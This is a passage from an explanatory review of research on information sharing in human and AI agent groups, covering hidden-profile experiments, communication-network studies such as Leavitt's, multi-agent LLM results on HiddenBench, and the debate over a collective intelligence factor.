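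The third explanation is that people defend their first preference and follow other people's. In a 2010 experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave participants invented information about what other group members preferred. Of these participants, 28% found the right answer, compared with 61% of those who heard nothing about preferences. Among face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded when they discussed the facts before their preferences, compared with 7% when they discussed their preferences first. Faulmüller and colleagues calculated that almost half of all groups would fail because of members' own first preferences, even if they exchanged every fact.

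In *Process gains in group decision making*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) changed the usual procedure so that only individual limitations could get in the way, to see how much of the failure comes from the group and how much from its members. People did better under these conditions than real groups did, but still didn't solve every hidden profile. Real groups did better than their members' average before the discussion, so talking helped. The group process seemed to do harm because members pooled too little information, not because they favoured shared facts.

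That fits the stronger correlation for coverage. It also matters for choosing a remedy, because if members only stop repeating what everyone knows, their discussion becomes less biased but the others still don't learn about the fire.

The experiments on preferences support keeping context-limited workers apart, at least until they have reported their facts, because workers can't follow preferences they never hear. But a worker who doesn't know about an evacuation has even less reason to mention a fire than the village leaders had.

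### What helps people share

Nicholson and colleagues report that changing a group's size didn't help it share private facts or make better decisions, and neither did making it answer to an outside audience. When each member had to argue for a different candidate, members shared more private facts but decisions didn't improve. Sharing and decisions both improved when the group included a dissenting minority, when members had to rank all the options, or when they knew more about who knew what. Researchers have studied that last condition in more detail in work teams.

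In one of the experiments Nicholson and colleagues review, groups that used a devil's advocate made better decisions but reported more personal friction. Nicholson and colleagues instead had members imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and explain why. In a hiring task, this improved both the exchange of information and the decision.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that members shared more information when discussion was structured or cooperative, and when the task had a demonstrably correct answer. Members shared less when their knowledge overlapped less, even though groups whose members know different things have the most to gain from sharing.

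*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI facilitator with 138 groups of three people, who had to pick the best of three job candidates. The facilitator, GPT-5, summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and sometimes argued for another candidate. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. The share of groups in which all three members voted for the best candidate rose from 33% to 57%. The result was the same whether the model addressed the whole group or each member privately.

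The evidence that better sharing produced this gain is less clear. Groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of their six private facts about the best candidate without help, 2.3 with a shared facilitator, and 1.9 with private facilitators. The increase with private facilitators was not significant, but those groups decided just as well as groups with a shared one. Groups with either kind of facilitator were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Since a group counted as correct only if everyone agreed, some of the improvement may have come from agreement rather than information. Imel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI facilitator led members to share more but didn't improve their decisions.

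### Groups of language models

Li and colleagues wrote three of the HiddenBench tasks, adapted five from studies with people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when each agent had only its own share and had not yet discussed the task with the others.

The researchers tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, including the 2025 models GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. After discussion, agents with divided information chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in groups, at 67%. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in groups.

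People also had trouble when information was divided among them. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues wrote, discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts from the start scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people and a little under a third for GPT-4.1. The human results come from only 24 groups, including those with full information.

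Discussion helped larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents less, adding 35 percentage points for groups of three but only one for groups of seven. The decline was not steady, as groups of six did better than groups of five. Li and colleagues had only five tasks for each group size above four. Each extra agent also brought one more private fact that the group needed, which made the group less likely to hear all the facts. Splitting the evidence among more agents could therefore cause much of the decline, even if agents in larger groups communicate just as well.

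To find out where the failure occurs, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks:

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 correct | Gemini-2.5-Flash correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Discussion with a secretary who summarised every round | 24% | 71% |
| Two-stage exchange | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent's first message included all its facts | 93% | 98% |

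In the first stage of the two-stage exchange, which lasts two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason the leading option might be wrong. In the second stage, each agent summarises the best evidence and what remains uncertain, then votes. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

The results under forced disclosure show that the agents could use the facts once they had them, but had failed to bring them up on their own. The improvement may be smaller on the full set of four-agent tasks, because GPT-4.1 scored 32% there in ordinary discussion, far above its 4% on these 18.

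Other changes were less dependable. On the three handwritten tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy from 23% to 37%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 47%. Adding one agent who always disagreed roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%. The standard instructions probably made the results worse, since they told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences.

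### Newer models

Some later models still have this problem. In *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), groups of GPT-5.5 agents always solved a hidden-profile task under the basic conditions, while groups of Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents never did. All the scores were multiples of a third, which suggests that each was based on very few votes, so the contrast is weak evidence about which model is better. Giving agents advice based on theories of collaboration didn't help. They sometimes took it as advice to be polite and agreed too soon.

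Imel and colleagues ran HiddenBench with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with its extended reasoning switched off. Its groups voted correctly 25% of the time, although the model was right 90% of the time when it had all the facts. A search of the transcripts found that agents stated only 1.7% of the private facts in full. The true figure is probably higher, because the search missed paraphrases and the agents were still under the instruction to write only one or two sentences. But the discussion had made the wrong option more convincing, since a fresh copy of the model was right only 26% of the time after reading all of it, compared with 36% when it had no notes.

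The order in which agents share evidence and recommendations can matter for models, as it does for people. Imel and colleagues asked agents to state their evidence before making a recommendation. This made a reader of the transcript about 31 points more accurate with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but made no detectable difference with Qwen2.5-7B.

Part of the trouble may be that models don't spontaneously consider what someone else knows. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models requests from users who had misunderstood their own problem. GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions improved by 13 points on average when it was told to work out the user's beliefs first and then use them. So the model could use another person's point of view better than it did by default.

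Other researchers have built the request for facts into the procedure. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a controller monitors the discussion for signs such as repetition or early agreement. It can challenge the leading answer or ask the agent that has spoken least for a fact that no one has mentioned. The controller needs no information about what is missing. This procedure improved decisions across 12 models, and groups sometimes did better than agents that had all the evidence from the beginning.

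In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026), agents simply forwarded their private facts. The researchers compared these groups with independent agents that used the same total computation and each saw one member's information. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the group was right about a third more often than the independent agents, even when a correct answer from any one of them counted as a success. Even a perfect judge choosing among the independent answers would therefore have done worse than the group. When all agents had the same information, existing discussion methods did not even beat a majority vote with the same computation. The researchers also trained models mainly on their own opening messages, keeping only those that covered the agent's private facts, and the trained groups did better on HiddenBench.

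This is good evidence that passing facts on is worthwhile when agents hold different facts. It isn't a direct test of the factored cognition hypothesis, because none of the independent agents had the full context.

Agents can also answer correctly when their joint account of a situation is missing information. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided reliable information about patients and disasters among agents, then checked both their answers and their joint account. In two comparisons with a model that had all the information, the agents' accuracy on the questions was 7% and 12% lower, while the score for their joint account was about 34% lower in both. The questions often didn't depend on the missing information. In a tree of sub-questions, the gaps would matter if a worker reused such an account to answer a different question.

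### When sharing everything defeats the purpose

After forced disclosure, every agent in HiddenBench has the full context. The 93% and 98% figures therefore measure how well agents decide when they have all the facts, and they don't support keeping contexts small. The tasks are also tiny. An agent starts with about four shared facts on average and exactly one private fact, so full disclosure means reading three more short statements. Even in the two-stage exchange, where each agent shares one or two facts in each of two rounds, agents can state most of what they know.

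Sharing everything is impractical for larger problems. Suppose 100 workers each read ten pages of a 1,000-page record. If they all forward everything, whoever combines their reports must still read 1,000 pages. If each worker sends only one page, the combiner reads 100, but each worker has to decide which nine pages to leave out without knowing what the others have found.

Imel and colleagues tested two simple rules for choosing which facts to keep, in tasks that varied who held the useful and the misleading facts. One rule kept the facts that the fewest agents had stated. With room for about 60% of the material, it led to the right decision at least 90% of the time when the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared. When they swapped the two, it succeeded only 18% to 40% of the time. HiddenBench contains only tasks of the first kind, so its results will overstate how well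 a method that favours rare facts works in general.

The other rule kept the facts relevant to the decision. It did better on average, but in the classic hidden profile it was 20 to 32 points worse than keeping rare facts, because misleading facts are relevant too. In one task, a hospital is choosing a scanner supplier, and one firm has passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Both facts are true and relevant, and a memory that keeps only the first will make the firm look too good. Across all the rules, accuracy depended on the balance of evidence among the remaining facts, which a worker who holds only one of them can't see.

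Asking for facts takes less communication than forwarding them all, but someone has to ask the right questions. In the evacuation task, someone could ask each leader, "What do you know about the bridge, the tunnel or the driveway?" The first leader would mention the river, and the third would mention the truck. The second might think of the dam. The fourth would probably say nothing, because only the third leader's reply connects the fire with the tunnel. After hearing that reply, the person asking would have to ask a second question, "Does anyone know what happened to the truck?"

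## Experiments and simulations on communication networks

In most hidden-profile experiments, any member can speak to any other. Other researchers have fixed who may contact whom and measured the effect. A tree of sub-questions also restricts contact, because each worker exchanges messages only with the worker above and the workers below. Siblings (workers answering parts of the same question) cannot talk to each other.

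### Five people and six symbols

In the 1940s, Alex Bavelas, a psychologist at MIT, described communication networks mathematically, for instance by how close each person is to everyone else. Leavitt (1949) built on his ideas in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, testing four networks on 100 students in groups of five.

Each student had a card showing five of six possible symbols. Every card lacked a different symbol, so only one symbol appeared on all five cards, and everyone had to find out which. The students sat around a table with partitions between them and could communicate only by passing written notes through slots. By blocking some of the slots, Leavitt created four networks:

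- In the wheel, one central person exchanged notes with each of the other four.
- In the chain, the five formed a line.
- In the Y, a central person had three contacts, one of whom also passed notes to and from the fifth member.
- In the circle, each person had two neighbours.

Any of these groups could solve the problem with eight notes, four to bring the information to one person and four to send out the answer. For n people, the minimum is 2(n − 1) notes. The circle could also finish in three rounds of simultaneous notes, the fewest possible for five people, but this required 14 notes and a schedule that everyone followed.

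Five groups worked on each network, and each group solved 15 problems.

| Average per group | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct solution (seconds) | 50 | 53 | 35 | 32 |
| Fewest notes for a correct solution | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in all 15 problems | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors in the last eight problems | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
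| Members' enjoyment of their job (0 to 100) | 66 | 62 | 58 | 47 |

By the fourth or fifth problem, the wheel groups were sending everything to the centre and getting the answer back. The circle groups never settled on a procedure, and most members sent notes until they had an answer. Circle members enjoyed their jobs the most but had the lowest opinion of their groups. The times in the table are each group's best, and Leavitt considered ordinary times too variable to compare the networks.

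One group made 34 of the 49 errors on the wheel network. Its central member mistook the other members' information for answers and passed it on to everyone. A worker who combines replies in a tree could make the same kind of mistake, and its siblings would be unable to point it out.

The circle groups made the most errors but corrected 61% of them, compared with 37% in the chain. Their members more often objected in notes that an answer was impossible because their own card didn't have that symbol. Each wrong symbol was missing from exactly one card, so only one person could disprove a given wrong answer, and that person had to see it first. In a tree, workers only send answers upwards. If the worker at the top of the tram example had sent the finished calculation back down, the worker who priced the buses might have asked about the second fleet. This check would take little work, though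 it would also show the workers more of the whole.

Some students improved their notes by sending the one symbol they lacked instead of the five they had. The answer was then the symbol that nobody lacked. In the two circle groups where someone thought of this, all five members were doing it by the end. Members of four wheel groups also thought of it, but in at least one case the others ordered the member who suggested the method not to use it. These are very few groups, but they show that the people doing the work can improve an interface if they can tell each other about the improvement.

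### Do harder problems need more open networks?

In a 1964 review of the experiments, the psychologist Marvin Shaw concluded that central networks are better for simple problems and more open ones for complex problems. On a complex problem, the person in the centre can have too much to read and decide. Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt, in *Team Network and Performance*, describe the later evidence similarly, but note that it comes from problems with a defined set of solutions. They suggest that on open-ended problems, a central network might discover better solutions but struggle to compare them, while an open network might compare solutions well but consider too few.

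Shaw's rule is disputed. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, cite 1960 work by Mauk Mulder in which centralized networks did better on difficult problems too, once the group had centralized its decision-making. According to *Shared language in the team network performance association*, researchers still disagree about which kind of network is better for complex, unfamiliar tasks.

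Each parent in a tree (a worker who asks sub-questions) is the centre of a small wheel. Adding levels keeps down the number of replies each parent receives, but it doesn't make them easier to combine. Mulder's result is encouraging for groups that can practise, but a parent in a tree may have no more practice than Leavitt's central students had on their first problem.

### A landscape with two peaks

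Anyone who saw all five of Leavitt's cards could be certain of the answer. In many other problems, people can score a solution but can't tell whether a better one exists. Researchers often study such problems with the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. N is the number of elements in a solution, and K is the number of other elements that affect each element's contribution to the score.

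Suppose a town must make three yes-or-no choices about its bus line: raised platforms, wide doors and ticket machines at the stops. Here N = 3. Let K = 1, so the points for each choice depend on that choice and the next one on the list, with the first counting as next after the last. A choice earns 6 points if it and the next are both "no", 9 if both are "yes", 2 if it is "no" and the next is "yes", and 3 if it is "yes" and the next is "no".

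| Number of choices set to "yes" | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 |
| One | 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 |
| Two | 9 + 3 + 2 = 14 |
| Three | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |

If a planner starts with three "no"s, changing any one of them lowers the score from 18 to 11. A planner who makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements therefore stays at 18, although 27 is possible. Researchers call such a landscape rugged because it has more than one peak. Real NK models usually have more elements and draw the points at random.

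The example also shows a risk of dividing work. If three workers each controlled one choice and knew the other two settings, all three would correctly report that changing their own setting would make things worse. With K = 0, the sub-tasks would be self-contained, so each worker could find the best setting alone. The larger K is, the less a worker can learn by varying one element while the others stay fixed.

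David Lazer and Allan Friedman used this model in a 2007 simulation. Each agent copied the best solution among its neighbours if that solution beat its own. Otherwise it looked for an improvement by making a small change to its own solution.

Suppose Ann is at 18, with three "no"s, and Ben is at 14, with two "yes"es. If Ben sees Ann's solution, he copies it, and both are stuck at 18. If he doesn't see it, he can change his last "no" and reach 27, and Ann can copy him later. According to Shore and colleagues' summary of the simulation, highly connected groups did better at first because good solutions spread quickly, but poorly connected groups kept more solutions in use and eventually found better ones.

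Wu, who adapted Lazer and Friedman's model, found that agents can preserve a variety of solutions without a slower network by copying a neighbour who is doing better, instead of always the best one, as long as they don't copy too often.

In a tree, Ben cannot copy Ann because siblings never see each other's work. But a parent who receives both solutions and keeps the higher-scoring one will also end up with 18. To reach 27, the parent has to let Ben finish his search or notice that his solution is one step from a better one.

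### Why people did better in fast networks

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got the opposite result with real people. *Collaborative learning in networks* reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched a two-dimensional map for high-scoring locations. Each person could see what their network neighbours had found. Across the eight networks Mason and Watts compared, groups did better in efficient networks, where information travels in fewer steps, than in inefficient ones.

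Clustering, the degree to which a person's contacts are also in contact with each other, may explain part of the conflict. Shore and colleagues point out that more efficient networks explored more in Mason and Watts's study and less in Lazer and Friedman's, but that more clustered networks explored less in both. Someone in a cluster may see several neighbours using the same solution and take this as a sign that it is good.

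People may also have followed a different copying rule from the simulated agents. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic simulated ten networks and could produce either result by changing how members learned from one another. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks are better when members follow the most common solution, and less connected ones are better when members copy the best performer. If Ben in the example had followed the most common solution, he would have ignored Ann's when most of the people he could see were using his.

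*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) presents a model in which agents can copy their contacts, but those with different skills can also work together on solutions that neither would reach alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same agents working independently. A line of agents connected only to their immediate neighbours did better than a fully connected group when copying dominated, but worse when agents mainly collaborated.

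These explanations are compatible, and together they make it unlikely that either fast or slow networks are better in general. Isolating workers helps most when they would otherwise abandon their own ideas for someone else's. It does the most harm when two workers each hold half of an idea, because only the parent can combine the halves, and only if both appear in the replies.

### Sharing facts without sharing theories

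Shore and colleagues designed a task that required both gathering facts, as Leavitt's students did, and searching for solutions, as Lazer and Friedman's agents did. Groups of 16 had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out an imaginary terrorist attack, on what target, where and when. Members could search a collection of 69 to 83 clues once a minute, pass clues to their neighbours and look at their neighbours' current answers. Each part of the answer took about five clues on average.

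The researchers ran the task 51 times on four networks, three of which show the effect most clearly. The "caveman" network had four tight clusters of four people. In the ring network, none of a person's neighbours were connected to each other. The "rewired" network was a version of the caveman network with some links within clusters replaced by links between clusters.

| | Caveman | Rewired caveman | Ring |
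|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps between two members | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Clues found for each different clue | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Different theories entered | 35 | 41 | 41 |

The figures for clues and theories are estimates for groups doing the task for the first time with one set of clues. People in clusters wasted less effort finding the same clues again because they knew what their neighbours had, but they did not search more. They also came up with fewer different theories. Clustering seems to explain this better than speed does, because the rewired network and the ring had almost the same number of theories, although one had the shortest paths and the other the longest. The clustered networks still did better overall on this task.

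Workers in a tree don't need to communicate to avoid duplicate searches if their parent gives each of them a different sub-question. But the parent has to identify in advance which searches would overlap.

Limiting when people talk might keep the benefits of contact without losing variety. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer tested this in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (2018), where members of three-person groups repeatedly looked for the shortest route through a set of cities. Groups whose members never saw each other's routes found the best route more often than groups whose members always did, but their average route was worse. Groups whose members saw each other's routes only some of the time found the best route about as often as the first kind, and their average was about as good as the second's. In a tree, siblings could likewise finish a first answer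 alone and then comment on one another's.

Hutchins reached a similar conclusion about timing from a simulation in *Cognition in the Wild*. Each simulated person had a set of linked ideas, some supporting and some contradicting each other, and settled on an interpretation in which the ideas fitted together. When they communicated strongly from the start, the group soon settled on one interpretation, and evidence against it had little effect. When they formed their own views first, the group held several interpretations but then needed a way to choose between them. The simulation shows how early communication could do harm, but not how often it does so in real crews.

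Another simulation by Hutchins, with Brian Hazlehurst, shows a benefit of regular contact. According to *Cognition, Distributed*, simulated individuals who interacted developed a shared vocabulary and later short, conventional sequences of words. Individuals who learned alone also came to represent the world accurately, but without such a compact code. Workers who never have contact with each other can't develop one either, so they depend on the language and training they already have.

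*The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports the experiment most favourable to a tree, in which 1,620 people in seven networks tried to solve a murder mystery. Early clues pointed to the wrong answer, so groups had to change their minds as later clues arrived. Groups in more centralised networks learned from their members' discoveries without herding, because the people at the edge were relatively independent and less likely to get stuck on the early consensus. As in most group experiments, though, everyone knew the overall question.

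### Networks of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared a single AI agent with teams whose agents worked independently, reported to a coordinator, or talked to each other. On financial analysis, where agents could investigate different questions at the same time, teams with a coordinator performed about 81% better than the single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Whether a coordinator helps may therefore depend on whether the work can be done in parallel.

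He and colleagues let AI agents build their own networks. Four copies of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on HiddenBench, the set of hidden-profile tasks. Each agent could read only one message but could transfer that right to another agent. In about a third of cases, one agent collected enough of these rights to read everything and became a hub, like the centre of Leavitt's wheel.

| How the agents organised their reading | Correct | Cost, as a number of independent agents |
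|---|---|---|
| No transfers of reading rights | 50% | 20 |
| Transfers allowed | 68% | 21 |
| Transfers allowed, after a round of planning | 82% | 18 |
| Hub assigned by the researchers | 86% | 11 |

The last column gives the number of agents working alone that would have generated the same amount of text. The self-organised groups used about two thirds of their text for coordination, mainly to negotiate transfers and wait for the hub. When He and colleagues capped the reading rights so that no agent could read everything, the agents passed information through relays, mostly in two-level trees. They were right 69% of the time and generated as much text as 41 independent agents. Agents in a tree that the researchers designed were right 80% of the time and generated as much text as 11 independent agents.

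The other five models rarely or never formed hubs, so this ability to self-organise may be uncommon. But the 27-billion-parameter model could also write its own instructions from the rules alone, and these described the same kind of hub. Groups that followed the instructions didn't have to negotiate a structure during each task, and they were right 88% of the time at less than half the cost of the self-organised groups.

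Another test in the same paper is closer to a tree of sub-questions. The answer was spread over a collection of documents too large for any one agent to read in full. When four agents organised themselves, they opened many of the same documents and scored 20%. When the researchers had three agents read separate shares and a fourth combine their findings, the group scored 93%. The three readers didn't need to talk to each other because the documents were already divided among them.

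What the readers send also matters. On HiddenBench, groups that forwarded only their private facts were right 96% of the time. Groups whose shared record contained every fact along with the agents' comments were right 88% of the time, because some of the comments misled even agents that could see all the facts. Isolated siblings can't mislead one another this way, but they can still mislead the parent. A parent that asks for facts without conclusions gets some protection, but must do more of the reasoning alone.

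## Tests of a general intelligence of groups

Groups with the same task and the same means of communication still differ in how well they perform. Some psychologists think this is partly because groups differ in a general ability, so a group that is good at one task tends to be good at others. They call this ability the collective intelligence factor and estimate it from a group's scores on many different tasks. If they are right, a manager could give a new team a few short exercises to predict how it will do on a long project. Someone in charge of a tree of workers might also test it on questions with known answers before relying on it for questions that nobody can check.

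### How to read "43% of the variance"

The method comes from research on individuals. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, which he attributed to a general intelligence. To look for something similar in groups, researchers give each group a set of tasks and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tasks correlate. They then find the weighted total of the scores, called the first factor, that captures as much of the difference between groups as possible.

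Suppose that five tasks all correlate 0.29 with one another:

| | Puzzles | Ideas | Judgements | Planning | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Ideas | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Judgements | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Planning | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Typing | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |

If researchers rescale the scores so that each task has a variance of 1, the total variance is 5. Because the correlations are all equal, the first factor gives every task the same weight, and its variance is

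1 + 4 × 0.29 = 2.16

That is about 43% of 5.

The figure overstates how much the tasks share, because each of the five factors would account for 20% even if the tasks had nothing in common. In this table, what the tasks share accounts for 29% of the differences between groups on any one task. The other 71% is luck or a talent for that task alone. A group's score on one task would predict only about 8% (0.29²) of the variance on another. The total score on all five tasks would be a better predictor, because luck and special talents partly cancel out. It would correlate 0.44 with the score on a sixth task of the same kind.

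### The 2010 experiments

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies with 699 people in total. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, and the first factor accounted for 43% of the variance, compared with the usual 30% to 50% in research on individuals.

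Each group then played checkers against a computer. A group's score on the factor correlated 0.52 with its result, which corresponds to about 27% of the variance. The average intelligence of its members correlated 0.18 with the result, which was not significantly different from zero.

The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, and the first factor accounted for 44% of the variance. This time the later task was an architectural design problem. The factor again predicted how well the groups did, while their members' average intelligence, with a correlation of 0.18, did not. Another 63 people did the design problem alone, and their own intelligence predicted their results, with a correlation of 0.33. In samples of this size, the gap between 0.33 and 0.18 could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that individual intelligence matters less once people work together.

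Across both studies, the factor correlated 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Three other things predicted it somewhat better:

- Groups scored higher if their members were good at recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26).
- They scored lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41, measured only in groups that wore badges recording their speech).
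- They scored higher if they included more women (0.23), largely because the women did better on the eyes test.

Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the factor. Woolley and colleagues only observed how groups talked, so they could not tell whether taking turns helps a group or whether one person tends to take over when a group is struggling.

Four years later, Engel, Woolley and others reported in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* that the factor also appears when groups communicate only by text. They tested 68 groups of four on online tasks. *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, which reuses the data, says the tasks included thinking of uses for a brick and copying long passages into a shared editor. The first factor accounted for 49% of the variance in face-to-face groups and 41% in text groups. The eyes test predicted the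 factor equally well in both, even though members of the text groups couldn't see one another's eyes, so the test probably measures a more general skill at working out what other people are thinking. A worker who writes a sub-question for someone else also needs that skill.

### Effort and members' ability

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that the evidence for the factor was weak. One of their objections was that it explains little of the variance on many of the tasks. In the first 2010 study, for example, groups' scores on the factor correlated 0.86 with their scores on visual puzzles but only 0.38 with brainstorming, so the factor explained about 14% of the variance in brainstorming scores. Even 14% is an overestimate, because the factor was calculated partly from those scores.

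They also suspected that some groups had hardly tried. Suppose scores on different tasks are unrelated among groups that try, but one group in ten doesn't try and scores two standard deviations lower on every task. This alone would produce correlations of about 0.26 between tasks, nearly as high as those in the 2010 study. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018) that the data do not support this explanation and that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the correlations, but they agreed that researchers need better measures.

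Another objection is that a group whose members are all clever will tend to do well at everything, which would produce a general factor without any special property of the group. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested this in 2017 in three studies with 312 people, and found that members' intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences in group intelligence. In the 2010 studies, the average correlation between the two was 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the differences.

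Part of this gap may come from the choice of tasks. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, argue that a weak link with members' test scores is unsurprising because Woolley's team took its group tasks from research on organisations rather than from established intelligence tests. In their own experiment, members' average intelligence correlated 0.69 with their group's score on matrix puzzles, in which people complete a pattern of shapes.

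But this can't be the whole explanation. In the first 2010 study, members also did matrix puzzles alone, and their average score correlated at only 0.19 with their group's score on such puzzles. The two experiments had 29 and 40 groups, and the results are far apart even for samples that small. Nobody seems to have explained the difference.

### Results from other teams

In 2021 Rowe, Hattie and Hester reviewed 19 samples containing 1,359 groups. Every attempt by Woolley's team reproduced the original result. None of the seven samples from other researchers fully reproduced it, though some did in part. Bates and Gupta, for example, found one strong factor but attributed it to the members' intelligence.

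According to a later summary by Rowe and colleagues, the same review found an average correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on a task outside the battery, about half the figure for checkers. Members' average intelligence correlated only 0.06 with performance on such tasks, but that figure came from just five samples. Earlier meta-analyses, which covered many more kinds of group work, had put the correlation between members' intelligence and group performance at about 0.28. Testing members individually might therefore predict a group's performance as well as testing the group together. All but one of the samples behind the 0.26 also came from Woolley's team, so there is hardly any independent evidence that the factor predicts performance outside the battery.

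Rowe and colleagues published an independent test in 2024. They tested 85 Australian students, in 29 groups, on vocabulary, matrix puzzles, brainstorming and questions about a short film. Two factors fitted the scores better than one. One covered vocabulary, which depends on what people already know, and the other covered the remaining tasks. Neither turn-taking, scores on the eyes test, nor the proportion of women significantly predicted the groups' scores.

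The groups then imagined that they had crashed on the moon and ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival. A group's score on the battery did not predict how closely its ranking matched that of experts. But an experimenter with 29 groups would miss a real correlation of 0.26 about three times in four, so this result rules out only a strong effect. Thirty of the students also shared their marks for group assignments at university. These marks correlated 0.47 with the score of the student's group in the experiment and 0.40 with the student's own intelligence, so the group test predicted marks only slightly better.

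*Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams* (Graf, Gimpel and Barlow, 2019) combined 13 studies with 745 teams. The average correlation between types of task was practically zero, and the first factor accounted for only 17% of the variance. This looks like the strongest evidence against a general intelligence of groups, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2021 review, which included many of the same samples and found that 163 of 171 correlations between tasks were positive. Graf and colleagues adjusted their figures for whether teams had worked in person or online, and described the results as initial. The positive correlations are probably real, though modest.

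### Collaboration, and three proposed components

Woolley's team replied to its critics with much more data. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, analysed 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. It accounted for 44% of the variance on average and predicted performance on tasks outside the battery. How members collaborated predicted a group's score best, followed by their individual skill and then the group's composition. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that collaboration was about twice as important as skill.

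The analysis covers so many groups that small samples are no longer a serious objection. But Rowe and colleagues point out that all 22 studies came from the team, and that it left out published studies by other researchers, most of which disagree with its findings. So the analysis can't settle why other researchers get different results. Also, no one assigned groups to collaborate well or badly, so the ranking of collaboration above skill describes what good groups have in common and may not show what would improve a weak one.

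In November 2025, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley divided the factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, using a theory from *Understanding Collective Intelligence*. Roughly, memory concerns how a group uses what its members know, including who knows what. Attention concerns whether members stay focused on the right things, and reasoning concerns how they make decisions together. The model is hierarchical, meaning that tasks that draw on the same component correlate most strongly, but the components also correlate with one another.

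The numbers of studies, people and groups match those in Riedl and colleagues, so this is a new analysis of the same data rather than a replication. The model fitted best for established groups, whose members had had time to get used to one another. Workers who each answer one question and then stop would not have that time.

Researchers have now proposed quite different structures, partly from the same data:

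| Analysis | Groups | Proposed structure |
|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues | 192 | One general factor, distinct from members' intelligence |
| Bates and Gupta | 106 | One general factor, mostly members' intelligence |
| Graf and colleagues | 745 | Generating ideas, resolving conflicts, carrying out tasks |
| Rowe and colleagues | 29 | Existing knowledge, handling new problems |
| Riedl and colleagues | 1,356 | One general factor |
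| Kommol and colleagues | 1,356 | Memory, attention and reasoning, under one general factor |

Some of this disagreement is expected because a factor can only reflect the tasks in the battery. For example, a battery without vocabulary questions can't produce a vocabulary factor. Most batteries also have only five to ten tasks, which is very few for telling three components apart. The data seem to support a weak general tendency for groups that do well on one task to do well on others, but not yet any particular account of what that tendency consists of.

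### Groups that can all see the task

In these experiments, members usually knew the whole task and could talk or type freely. They decided among themselves who would do what, and often did not need to divide the work. Rowe and colleagues note that nearly all the tasks in the standard online battery, such as sudoku and memorising pictures, seem to come from tests for individuals.

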